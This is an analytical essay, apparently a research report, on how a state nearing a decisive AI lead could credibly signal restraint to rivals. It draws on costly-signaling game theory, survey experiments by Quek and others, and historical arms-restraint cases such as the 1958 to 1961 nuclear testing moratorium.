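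In one respect, reducible costs work better for promises of restraint than for threats. A successful threat prevents war, so the sender gets no refund, whereas a promise of restraint succeeds when neither side attacks, which is also when the sender gets its money back. But an honest sender may be attacked anyway, and in Patell and Guest's model it then loses the payment on top of the cost of the war. A sender that had only tied its hands would lose nothing extra, because it had not broken its word.

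Reducible costs also keep their advantage over tied hands, since nobody has to punish the sender afterwards. But Patell and Guest warn that the gains from using a decisive lead could be so great that even a very large deposit would not deter an aggressive sender.

Few ordinary purchases meet the condition. Investment in trade comes fairly close, since a country that builds ports and pipelines to serve a rival earns the money back over years of peaceful exchange. But Yoder argues that economic ties reassure a rival only if they favor the rival, because a hostile sender would gladly accept ties that favored itself. Ties that favor the rival also leave an honest sender open to pressure. And a country with a decisive lead might be able to seize the profits of the trade instead of losing them.

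The political route has a similar weakness. A leader who promises restraint may lose support among voters who think her weak, and win it back if the peace holds. But the same voters might forgive her if she broke the promise and achieved dominance. Since she would recover her popularity either way, the early loss would give her no reason to keep her word. An arrangement designed for the purpose, such as escrow, is more likely to make recovering the loss depend on keeping the promise.

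### Does spending on safer AI count?

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of reducible costs are investments in more interpretable AI models, commitments to help develop standards for AI investment, and alternative design principles for systems that use AI. Whether these qualify depends on what a sender would get back if it broke its promise.

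Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. It costs money now and may pay off later, because developers can find faults more easily and customers may trust the product more. But a country that planned to dominate its rivals would benefit too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends such research partly so that the United States can keep its technological edge and use AI confidently in high-stakes settings. Spending for that purpose does little to reassure a rival that fears American dominance. It is a sunk cost that happens to pay off, and it could even make breaking a promise more profitable.

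Patell and Guest similarly treat research on making models follow a published specification of their behavior as a mixture of sunk and installment costs. They expect it to have limited value as a signal unless a public promise of restraint goes with it, because developers and governments have good reasons to fund the research anyway.

Interpretability spending could do more to support a narrower promise, such as a developer's promise not to release any model whose dangerous behavior it cannot explain. Good tools make that promise easier to keep, much as shelters make a threat of war easier to carry out. A developer that meant to release its models regardless would still use the tools to fix faults, but would benefit less from them. This difference in benefit is a reducible cost, though it may be a small part of the total.

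A commitment to help develop investment standards is closer to an installment cost, because most of the work comes later. The participant could benefit from shaping rules that its competitors have to follow, then ignore those rules itself. It would have to comply to recoup its costs only if, for example, investors refused to fund companies that broke the standards.

Design principles have more promise. An air force might pledge to have a person approve every drone strike and build its whole system around that rule, with secure communication links, control stations and trained operators. If it keeps the pledge, it needs all of these anyway and has only paid for them early. If it lets the drones choose their own targets, it wastes much of that investment. How much a rival should trust this signal depends on how easily the air force could remove the rule. If a software update could remove it,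 the air force would lose the use of some control stations and operators but keep a fleet of drones that could attack without them.

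## Do receivers believe costly signals? The experiments

In the models, a rival works out what a signal would cost each type of sender and draws the right conclusion. Real people may not reason this way. Past crises are poor tests of this because governments in a crisis receive many signals at once, and it is hard to tell which ones had an effect. Experimenters can change the cost of a signal and keep everything else the same. They have mostly studied threats, though a few have studied promises and peaceful gestures.

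### A test of all four costs

Quek ran a separate experiment for each of his four kinds of cost, with a total of 1,707 American adults. They took part on 5 and 6 December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read about two countries, X and Z, in a dispute over territory. X sends a signal threatening war if Z does not withdraw. Quek left out real countries so that respondents would not rely on their existing opinions of them.

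Each respondent saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible-cost experiment, for example, X has already incurred the cost and recovers all of it if it carries out its threat, but none if it doesn't. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

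| Kind of cost | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 10 | Change from 0 to 2 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | −0.43 | +0.85 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | −0.27 | +0.46 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +0.93 | +1.84 |

A high price clearly made the threat more believable when the cost was sunk or reducible. The evidence for installment costs is weak. If their price made no difference, a rise as large as 0.35 would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and a receiver may also doubt that the sender will keep paying. For tied hands, the corresponding probability is 3.5 percent, which is only modest evidence because Quek made twelve such comparisons.

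A price of 2 raised the average rating only when X could get it back. In the other three experiments the rating fell slightly, though each fall could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might not help a sender, because it shows that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. Respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so a price of 2 may have looked like reluctance. Quek guesses that reducible costs did better because even a small payment gives X something to recover by following through.

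### Free threats with different ratings

The low-cost result depends heavily on the threats that cost nothing. At a price of 0, X pays nothing whatever it does, so all four experiments describe the same situation and their ratings should have been about equal. Instead, the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of raising the price from 0 to 10 in any experiment except the one on reducible costs.

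Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Quek assigned people to the experiments at random and about 140 people read each version. The wording is a more likely cause. In the reducible-cost experiment, people read that X would get back 0 if it carried out its threat, which may have sounded as though X had nothing to gain by fighting. In the tied-hands experiment, they read that X would pay 0 in that case, which may have made fighting sound free.

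X has the same incentive to keep its word under tied hands as under a fully reducible cost. Under either signal, backing down leaves it 2 worse off at the low price and 10 worse off at the high price. The ratings match this closely. At a price of 2, they were 4.18 for tied hands and 4.04 for reducible costs, and at a price of 10 they were 4.91 and 4.95. Only the ratings of free threats differed much between the experiments, and ratings rose more steeply for reducible costs because they started lower. At a price of 2, a reducible signal was no more believable than a tied-hands signal, and slightly less believable than the free threat in the tied-hands experiment.

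The comparison within the reducible-cost experiment is still sound because only the number changed between versions. People responded to a refund of 2 and responded more to a refund of 10. At the high price, they also found a reducible cost more convincing than a sunk one, as the theory predicts. But the results don't show that a sender with little to spend should choose reducible costs over tied hands. That comparison would have been much clearer if all four experiments had used the same version of the free threat.

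Respondents also had no reason to doubt the refund, because the text stated it as fact. A rival government would have to find out whether the sender had paid and whether it could get the money back some other way. Quek tested only full refunds and left partial ones to later research.

### Senders who pay and receivers who ignore it

In the survey, respondents judged somebody else's dispute and had nothing at stake. An earlier study, Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), tested sunk costs with people who played the game themselves, online or in a laboratory, for rewards that depended on their choices. Quek randomly assigned senders high or low resolve. A sender could make a threat for free or pay a sunk cost of 2 to make it. He set the payoffs so that the only equilibrium was a separating one, in which high-resolve senders pay and low-resolve senders don't.

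Senders behaved much as the theory predicts, with those of high resolve more likely to pay. But receivers were as likely to give way to a free threat as to a costly one, contrary to what senders had expected. Of those who received a free threat, 51 percent gave way in the Internet version and 56 percent in the laboratory version, which used participants from MIT. In the separating equilibrium, none should have given way, because a free threat reveals that the sender has low resolve.

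A signal can therefore cost enough to deter bluffers but too little to convince receivers. Quek's later survey fits this, since a sunk cost of 2 did not help there either, while a sunk cost of 10 did.

Enforcement worked better than signaling in the wider set of studies in Quek's (2013) dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War*. In his bargaining games, a commitment problem made war more common, and each of the three ways he tried to enforce agreements made it less common. The results for sunk-cost signals were mixed, with the same difference between senders and receivers. The enforcement results are mildly encouraging for a sender that wants to promise restraint, since its main difficulty is also commitment. But holding two players to an agreement in a laboratory is far easier than holding a country with a decisive lead to one.

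### Legislators and foreign publics

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, gave a survey experiment to members of the public and to decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both groups judged a state to be more resolved when it tied its hands and when it sank costs. This makes it harder to dismiss results from the general public as irrelevant to governments. But the experiment compared a costly signal with no costly signal, so it can't show how large a signal has to be.

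The legislators also disagreed about how credible the signals were, and their judgments depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. A sender therefore cannot assume that an experienced opponent will read its signal correctly. It has to know something about the particular people who will judge the signal, because one that persuades the average legislator may not persuade the few officials who would order a preventive attack.

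A signal based on audience costs also requires the receiver to realize that the sender's own public would punish the sender for backing down. Historians have found little sign that foreign leaders think about this. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) report an October 2025 experiment that tested whether 1,404 Americans would recognize these costs. Respondents read about a country in 2035 that objects to an American military base in a neighboring state. Its leader threatens to remove the base by force in only some versions. In all of them, the United States keeps the base and the leader does nothing.

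Respondents then said whether they expected the country's people to approve of how their leader had handled the crisis. The share expecting approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points if the country was a democracy and 30.0 points if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents had rated how likely an attack was. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 points for a dictatorship.

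So people can recognize another country's audience costs, and they don't think only democracies have them. But Takei and colleagues asked respondents directly about the foreign public, which a leader in a real crisis might never think to consider. Their experiment also compares a threat with silence, so some of the rise in expected attacks may come from hearing any threat at all. Quek found that about half of respondents believed even a costless one.

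### Reading peaceful signals

Receivers seem to apply a stricter standard to peaceful signals than to hostile ones. In a survey experiment described in *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans judged another state by what it did with its army. They took the mobilization of a small part of the army as real evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as evidence of goodwill. If rival governments react in the same way, a promise of restraint will have to be costlier than a threat to be believed, and one alarming step could undo several reassuring ones.

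Costly signals may also fail to reassure the people who most need reassurance. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Reassuring signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance. People who already distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the same signals, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. In an AI race, the officials most inclined to favor a preventive attack would probably be the most suspicious of the leader and therefore the hardest to reassure.

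Cost can also influence receivers when it carries no information. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, varied how much effort it took to send a promise. Recipients were more likely to trust promises that took more effort, but the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not expect those senders to be more trustworthy either. This is the opposite of what happened in Quek's games, where receivers overlooked a cost that did carry information. If receivers respond to effort in this way, an aggressive sender could put visible effort into a promise, gain some trust and lose nothing by breaking its word.

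### Records of restraint

A state may also reassure others by pointing to promises it has kept. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied how such a record and a state's power affect whether others believe its assurances. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents advised the United States in an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, which Japan administers. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts in the scenario take this to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

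The scenario varied in two ways. Either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. China had also made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands, and had since either kept to it or pressed Vietnam for more. Cebul and colleagues then asked participants whether China would still challenge the American military presence if the United States gave up the islands, and scored their confidence in China's restraint from 0 to 4.

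Average confidence was 1.99 when the United States was stronger and 1.81 when China was stronger. It was 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept its deal with Vietnam. Both differences are small, and China's record explains only about 2 percent of the variation in the answers. But respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand if it had kept the deal, and its good record did not make its threat any less believable.

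Greater Chinese power also made respondents more willing to give way, because it strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance. A leader that wants to avoid a preventive war can't count on this effect, since its rivals may choose to attack before it grows stronger. The experiment's scenario was also far from a decisive advantage, since China had superiority in one region and the United States was still a major nuclear power.

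A good record helped about as much whether China was the stronger side or the weaker one. That is useful to a strong state, which cannot easily make itself weaker but can build a record of keeping its word. The record in this experiment was also more informative than most, because China had kept a deal with Vietnam, a far weaker country that it could have exploited.

Every respondent read either that China had kept the deal or that it had pressed for more. None judged a China with no record, so the difference between the two groups could come from respondents punishing bad behavior rather than rewarding good behavior. In the version where China pressed for more, it had also acted aggressively, so respondents may have feared its ambitions rather than held a broken promise against it.

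Another experiment, in May 2024, kept the behavior the same and changed only whether it broke a commitment. Its 1,515 American respondents read that either China or Japan was planning a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some were also told that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 on a scale from 1 to 4, and in Japan's by 0.16. The share who thought they would probably believe a future commitment fell by 18 percentage points for China and by only 5 for Japan, and the drop for Japan could be due to chance.

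Breaking a commitment therefore damages a state's reputation, even among people in a third country. But the damage was limited, and it had no clear effect on whether respondents wanted their government to work with China or Japan. Respondents were also easier on an ally than on a rival, which is a problem for an American promise of restraint. If people in allied countries are equally lenient toward the United States, they may forgive it for breaking a promise to China, even though their governments are among those best placed to penalize it.

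Evidence on voters at home is mixed. Cebul and colleagues cite an experiment by Jack Levy and others in which the public punished leaders who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. A later attempt to repeat that experiment in the United States did not find this penalty, so the penalty may depend on the time and the conflict.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combined a promise of restraint with a reducible cost. Quek offered refunds only to a state that went to war. The studies of promises and assurances varied effort, power or past behavior, but the sender never had a deposit to lose.

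An experiment on restraint could describe a country that is about to gain an overwhelming technological lead and has put a deposit in escrow to back a promise of restraint. Respondents could play a rival government and choose whether to attack now or wait, since that choice matters more here than how they rate the promise on a scale. The size of the lead should vary across versions, because a deposit that reassures people about a small lead may look trivial beside a decisive one. The holder of the deposit should also vary, since respondents might trust a neutral bank but not a court in the leader's own country. Chinese officials or citizens would be more informative respondents than Americans, who made up most of the samples so far and would be on the side making the promise.

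## A model of restraint when one side is about to win the race

No experiment has yet tested a promise of restraint backed by a deposit, but game theory can be used to calculate how large the deposit would have to be. Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's game for this purpose. In Fearon's game, a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged. In the new version, a state A that is about to gain a decisive lead tries to show that it would not use the lead, and a rival B has to decide whether to attack before A gains it.

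### Moves and payoffs

A first learns its type, restrained or aggressive, while B knows only the probability of each. A then chooses the size of its signal, m, which may be zero. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If B attacks, the game ends and each side loses c. If B waits, A acquires its lead and either exploits it or refrains.

B loses V_B if A exploits its lead. V_B is larger than c, so B would rather fight a war now than let A exploit it later. An aggressive A gains V_D by exploiting its lead, while a restrained A gains nothing from doing so. If A refrains, both sides get 0, which represents ordinary peace.

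The moves are the same whichever of the four kinds of cost A uses. The kinds differ only in when and under what conditions A incurs the cost. The table shows A's payoffs, where g is V_D if A is aggressive and 0 if A is restrained.

| | B attacks | A exploits its lead | A refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | −c | g − m | 0 |
| **Reducible cost** | −c − m | g − m | 0 |
| **Sunk cost** | −c − m | g − m | −m |
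| **Installment cost** | −c | g − m | −m |

B's payoffs are the same in every row: −c if it attacks, −V_B if A exploits the lead and 0 if A refrains. For simplicity, Patell and Guest assume that B's attack always stops A from getting its lead, and that once A has the lead it can exploit B without any risk of losing.

### How large the signal has to be

The easiest way to solve the game is to start with A's last decision. Suppose A has tied its hands, or has made a deposit that it gets back only by refraining. An aggressive A then compares V_D − m with 0, and refrains when

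m ≥ V_D

If A is restrained, it would gain nothing from exploiting its lead and would lose m, so it refrains as well. B can anticipate this and waits if m is large enough.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, B would lose 100 if exploited, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from exploiting B. B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is aggressive. Without a signal, B expects to lose 40 by waiting (40 percent of 100) and 20 by attacking. So B attacks, and A loses 20 whether or not it is aggressive.

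If A sends a signal of 50, neither type of A gains by exploiting the lead. At exactly 50 an aggressive A is indifferent, so a careful sender would go slightly higher. B waits, A refrains, and both sides get 0. An aggressive A also sends the signal, giving up the chance to dominate B, because B would otherwise attack before A could use that chance.

A signal of 40 would achieve nothing. An aggressive A could still gain 10 by exploiting its lead, so B would still expect to lose 40 by waiting.

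The condition contains neither c nor V_B, so if B would attack without a signal, making the war somewhat more or less destructive doesn't change how large the signal must be. Instead, c and V_B determine whether A needs a signal at all. B waits without one if the chance that A is aggressive is no more than c/V_B, which is 20 percent here. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. If the expected shift in power is small compared with the cost of preventive action, the declining state has no reason to attack, and the rising state has no reason to reassure it. The rising state may even make threats to win extra concessions.

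### A signal that binds without informing

After seeing a signal of 50, B still thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is aggressive, because both types send the signal in this pooling equilibrium. The signal is still useful because it changes what an aggressive A will do, so B would wait even if it were certain that A was aggressive.

Fuerst found that promises backed by audience costs can avert a preventive attack in the same way. They reduce the rising state's incentive to break its word, and do so without revealing private information.

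B cannot also use the signal to learn which type of A it faces. For that to work, a restrained A would have to send the signal and an aggressive A would have to go without it, knowing that B would then attack. But an aggressive A will copy the signal, however large it is, because it loses 20 if it reveals its type and gets at least 0 if it copies, since it can always refrain later.

Sunk costs neither bind A nor reveal its type. An aggressive A that has publicly burned 50 still gains 50 by exploiting its lead, and burning more wouldn't change that. A restrained A would burn at most 20 to avoid losing 20 in a war. An aggressive A would burn up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and could then gain 50 by exploiting its lead. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type too.

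Fearon's sunk costs could separate types because the defenders most willing to fight also had the most to gain from being believed, whereas here the dishonest type has the most to gain. Installment costs fail for the same reason and with the same limits of 20 and 70, though A escapes the later installments if B attacks. Fuerst also found that sunk-cost signals have no strategic value when power is shifting. Patell and Guest see one indirect use for them, since a public that has watched its government spend heavily on a promise may be angrier if the government breaks it.

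### When the signal does reveal the type

Separation becomes possible if an aggressive A also suffers from leaving its lead unused. If A holds back, B may build powerful AI of its own, and the two may end up in a more unstable competition. Both types might worry about this, but Patell and Guest suggest that an aggressive A may worry more. They therefore let refraining cost an aggressive A an amount r and a restrained A nothing. Only the restrained type then sends the signal, provided that

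c ≤ r and V_D ≤ m − c

Under the first condition, an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than hold a lead it cannot use. Under the second, it would also rather fight now than exploit the lead and incur the penalty. In the example, r must be at least 20 and m at least 70. An aggressive A then gains nothing by sending the signal, so it doesn't send it and B attacks.

This outcome is more informative than pooling but less peaceful. War never happens when both types send a binding signal, but when only the restrained type sends it, B fights every aggressive A, which means a 40 percent chance of war in the example. A cannot simply choose the outcome it prefers. If r is above 20, no signal will make an aggressive A hold back, because it would rather fight at once. If r is below 20, both types can send a binding signal, but it has to be at least V_D + r to make up for the cost of refraining.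 For example, if r is 10, the signal has to be at least 60.

The run-up to the Second World War shows how better information can bring war closer. British leaders were at first unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and Britain and France made growing concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British became increasingly confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy. Powell uses the case to criticize models in which states fight only because they misjudge each other.

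States like an aggressive A that prefers an immediate war to an unused lead appear consistently in models of reassurance, according to Yoder. These states have the greediest aims and pursue them openly, even if this provokes damaging opposition, because waiting is worth too little to them.

Less greedy leaders can also find it costly to leave a lead unused. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. The parallel is loose, because Eisenhower was thinking of attacking, whereas the aggressive A in the model lets B attack. But it suggests that restrained governments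 may also find holding back costly, which would make that cost less useful for telling them apart from aggressive ones.

### What a deposit adds and what it risks

Tied hands and reducible costs give A different payoffs only if B attacks. A then loses c if it tied its hands and c + m if it made a deposit. B waits in the pooling equilibrium, but in practice it might attack despite an adequate signal, for instance because it overestimates what A would gain or suspects that the deposit is a sham.

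Suppose A expects a certain attack if it makes no deposit, and an attack with probability q if it makes one. The deposit is worth making only if

q(c + m) ≤ c

The remaining chance of an attack must be below about 29 percent with a deposit of 50, and below about 4 percent with a deposit of 500. The larger deposit is more convincing, but A has to be much surer that it will prevent an attack. A sender that ties its hands doesn't need to be this sure, because it loses 20 in an attack whether or not it signals. The difference would disappear if A got the deposit back after an unprovoked attack.

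On these payoffs alone, tying hands looks like the better choice, but the model assumes that A loses all of m whenever it exploits its lead. A political penalty may be hard to impose by then. If A would suffer only a fifth of the penalty it announced, it would have to announce a penalty of 250 to face a loss of 50.

A has already handed over the deposit, but if it gained a decisive lead, it might take the deposit back by force. If A had an even chance of recovering it, the deposit would have to be 100 for A's expected loss to be 50. Whether a deposit works better than a political penalty therefore depends on which one A would be less able to escape after gaining power.

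### The power shift problem

Now suppose A's lead is worth ten times as much to an aggressive government, so that V_D is 500. If A has sent a signal of 50, an aggressive A can accept the penalty and still be 450 better off. B expects this and attacks. To prevent the attack, A has to send a signal ten times as large, even though its present behavior and intentions haven't changed.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A signal has to fit the incentives A will have once it holds the lead, which may be far stronger than those it has today. The penalty for breaking its word may also shrink relative to the gain. If powerful AI makes A's economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 10 percent of its yearly output at the start will be worth only 1 percent by the time A decides whether to keep its word. Allies and trading partners may also matter less to A by then.

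Even a deposit that A is sure to get back becomes expensive at this scale. If tying up the money costs A 5 percent of its value, a deposit of 50 costs a restrained A 2.5, much less than the cost of a war. A deposit of 500 costs it 25, which is more than it would lose if B attacked, so it would not make the deposit.

Powell's models raise another difficulty. In them, as in Fearon's, a state that has become stronger demands a better bargain. War follows when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and each could secure 40 by fighting today, so that peace saves 20. If A will soon be able to take everything, the amount it can secure by force will rise by 60, which is more than 20, so B attacks before that happens.

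In this setting, a penalty of 40 for using force would be enough. A could then secure only 60 by force, an increase of 20, which is no larger than the surplus. The two sides would settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, which is no worse for B than fighting now. B needs no more than that to accept peace, so the penalty can be smaller than A's entire gain.

But a peace of this kind still leaves B much weaker. Patell and Guest avoid the issue by giving B a payoff of 0 whenever A refrains, as though A would make no demands. They define restraint as not threatening another country's survival, so a government could keep a promise of restraint and still use its lead to win concessions on trade, territory or technology. If B expected to lose 25 from such concessions, it would rather attack now and lose 20, even if it fully believed A's promise not to destroy it. The promise therefore also has to limit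 A's demands, so that B expects to lose less than 20 from them in this example.

### Doubt about the lead

So far, the model has assumed that B is certain A will get its lead. A real rival could not be certain, and its doubt makes A's task easier. In the original example, B expects to lose 40 by waiting. If A has only an 80 percent chance of getting the lead, B's expected loss falls to 32. At 50 percent it falls to 20, and B is willing to wait without any signal because it would also lose 20 by attacking.

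For chances above 50 percent, A still needs a signal. If B knew that every aggressive government would gain exactly 50, nothing smaller than 50 would do. But B is unlikely to know this. Suppose it thinks that an aggressive A's gain could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood. A signal of 30 then deters the 30 percent of aggressive governments that would gain less than 30. If k is the chance that the lead materializes, B waits when

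k × 0.4 × (1 − m/100) × 100 ≤ 20

The left side is B's expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the cost of attacking.

| Chance that the lead materializes | B's expected loss from waiting if A sends no signal | Smallest signal that keeps B from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **100 percent** | 40 | 50 |
| **80 percent** | 32 | 37.5 |
| **60 percent** | 24 | About 17 |
| **50 percent** | 20 | 0 |

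Doubt about A's motives has the same effect, because B multiplies the chance that A is aggressive by the chance of a lead. If B put these chances at 30 percent and 80 percent, a signal of about 17 would again be enough.

These smaller signals don't make B safe. With the smallest signal in each row, B still faces a 20 percent chance that A will exploit it, and B waits only because a guaranteed war looks no better. A signal can also become too small as A's technology advances. If B comes to think that the chance of a lead is 80 percent rather than 60, a signal of 17 is no longer enough, and B can still attack.

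A's expected gain from exploiting a lead also depends on how likely A thinks the attempt is to go wrong. Suppose success would be worth 500 to A, but A sees a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which would mean a loss of 4,000. Its expected gain is 450 minus 400, or 50, so a signal of 50 is again large enough. The power shift problem is worst when the lead leaves no realistic prospect of retaliation.

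But uncertainty doesn't always favor peace. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies power shifts caused by a state's own military investments. If rivals can see those investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace prevails. If the state can hide them, it may be tempted to complete them before its rivals can respond. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. In the example, B would have no reason to attack if it could see clearly that A was not pursuing a decisive lead. If B could not see inside A's laboratories, it might put the chance that A was pursuing one at 60 percent and attack if A had sent no signal. A therefore benefits from B's uncertainty about a program B knows to exist, but can be harmed if B is unsure whether there is a program at all.

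B may also have options besides attacking and waiting, such as limited containment. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) uses a formal model to show that containment can make a rising state's cooperation informative enough to prevent war between states with compatible goals, even if the shift in power is large. Patell and Guest's game does not include such an option. In the race for AI, B might contain A by restricting its access to chips or computing power, but only if this slowed A's progress enough to matter before A gained the lead.

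### When the government changes

In all these games, A's type is fixed when it sends the signal. Real governments change, and Patell and Guest call the resulting difficulty the type shift problem. To model it, they suppose that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p before it gets its lead. If B waits, it expects to lose pV_B, and if it attacks, it loses c. It therefore waits only if

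p ≤ c/V_B

In the example, the limit is 20 percent. If B thinks a change to an aggressive government is more likely than that, it attacks even after seeing the signal.

Patell and Guest present this as a weakness of the equilibrium in which both types send a signal backed by tied hands. But they assume that B is certain A was restrained when it sent the signal, and that a newly aggressive A would exploit its lead. Neither is true in that equilibrium. B still thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is aggressive, and it waits because a signal of 50 deters aggressive governments too. A government that turns aggressive later faces the same penalty as one that was aggressive from the start, so a change of type does no harm as long as m is at least as large as the new government's gain.

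The limit does matter if the new government would gain more than the old signal covered. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 50 today, but a future leader, excited by the prospect of world power, would gain 80. That leader could accept a penalty of 50 and still gain 30. B then waits only if it thinks there is at most a 20 percent chance that such a leader will be in charge when the lead arrives. A can respond by raising the signal to 80. The type shift problem is then another reason for a larger signal, much like the power shift problem.

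It also matters when the signal works by separating the types. Suppose r is 25 and the signal is 70, which is just enough to keep an aggressive A from sending it. If a restrained A sends the signal and then turns aggressive, it loses 20 by exploiting its lead and 25 by leaving it unused, so it exploits the lead. B correctly inferred from the signal that the old government was restrained, but the signal doesn't restrain the new one. A signal of 75 or more would separate the types and also restrain a new government.

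Governments that their rivals already trust may have the most to lose from a type shift. Suppose B thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that A is aggressive, so it would normally wait even without a signal. If each type has a one in four chance of turning into the other before the lead arrives, the chance that A will be aggressive by then rises to 30 percent, and B attacks. A good reputation therefore cannot replace a binding signal if the lead is still several elections away.

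A change of government can also weaken the penalty. Yoder quotes Fearon as saying that, over long periods, commitments don't attach as directly to the leader who made them, because leaders and circumstances change. Voters who would punish a president for breaking her own promise may not punish her successor for dropping it. The successor then faces a smaller m than B was relying on, even if she would gain no more from exploiting the lead. A deposit avoids this problem, since a new government loses the same assets as the old one if it breaks the promise. But a successor who cares less about those assets would still be less deterred by the prospect of losing them.

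## Unilateral restraint in earlier arms races

Governments have sometimes held back in an arms race without waiting for a treaty, and some of their promises had to last through new leaders and new crises. Four cases are well documented: the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the nuclear cuts that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1991, and the American pledge of 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests. None began as a negotiated treaty or agreement, unlike the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. All four concern testing or keeping weapons, so they resemble restraint in development more than restraint in use.

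| | Given up at once | Penalty for breaking the promise | Could rivals check? | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear testing, 1958** | Further tests, but not weapons production | Public anger and new tests by rivals | Partly | Tied hands |
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | The whole stockpile and the offensive program | Cost and delay of rebuilding, diplomatic damage | Hardly at all | Sunk cost that also makes the promise harder to break |
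| **Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991** | Many warheads, destroyed or moved to storage | An end to the other side's cuts | Only through what each side reported | Sunk cost for destroyed warheads, tied hands for stored ones |
| **Anti-satellite tests, 2022** | Almost nothing | Diplomatic embarrassment and more debris in orbit | Yes | Tied hands |

No sender in these cases used a reducible cost. None had paid anything that it would get back by keeping its word.

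### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and public fear of radioactive fallout grew. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how this fear gave restraint a political value. Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Soviet Union "on the spot". The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its tests, at the end of March 1958. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three governments agreed that talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three carried out more tests in September and October, which made stopping less of a sacrifice.

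The promise was also short. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to test again, as Time's *The Atom* (1960) reported, but it did not resume. After that, a government that wanted to resume testing mainly had to fear public anger and new tests by its rivals.

Rivals could check the promise only in part. In 1958 a conference of scientific experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But the governments never agreed on the inspections the network would also need.

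The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Two documents dated 7 September contain explanations, one from each side. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records Khrushchev telling Jawaharlal Nehru that France had kept testing during the negotiations, in defiance of UN resolutions, and that the world public had "remained calm". Khrushchev also complained that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the Western powers, and that the inspections Washington wanted amounted to espionage.

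He was defending himself to Nehru, who wanted the tests to stop, so these may not have been his real reasons. But if he believed that France had escaped punishment, he had grounds to expect only a small penalty for breaking his own promise. In the same conversation he assured Nehru that the largest bomb in the new series would have the force of 20 million tons of TNT, but on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded one with the force of about 50 million tons.

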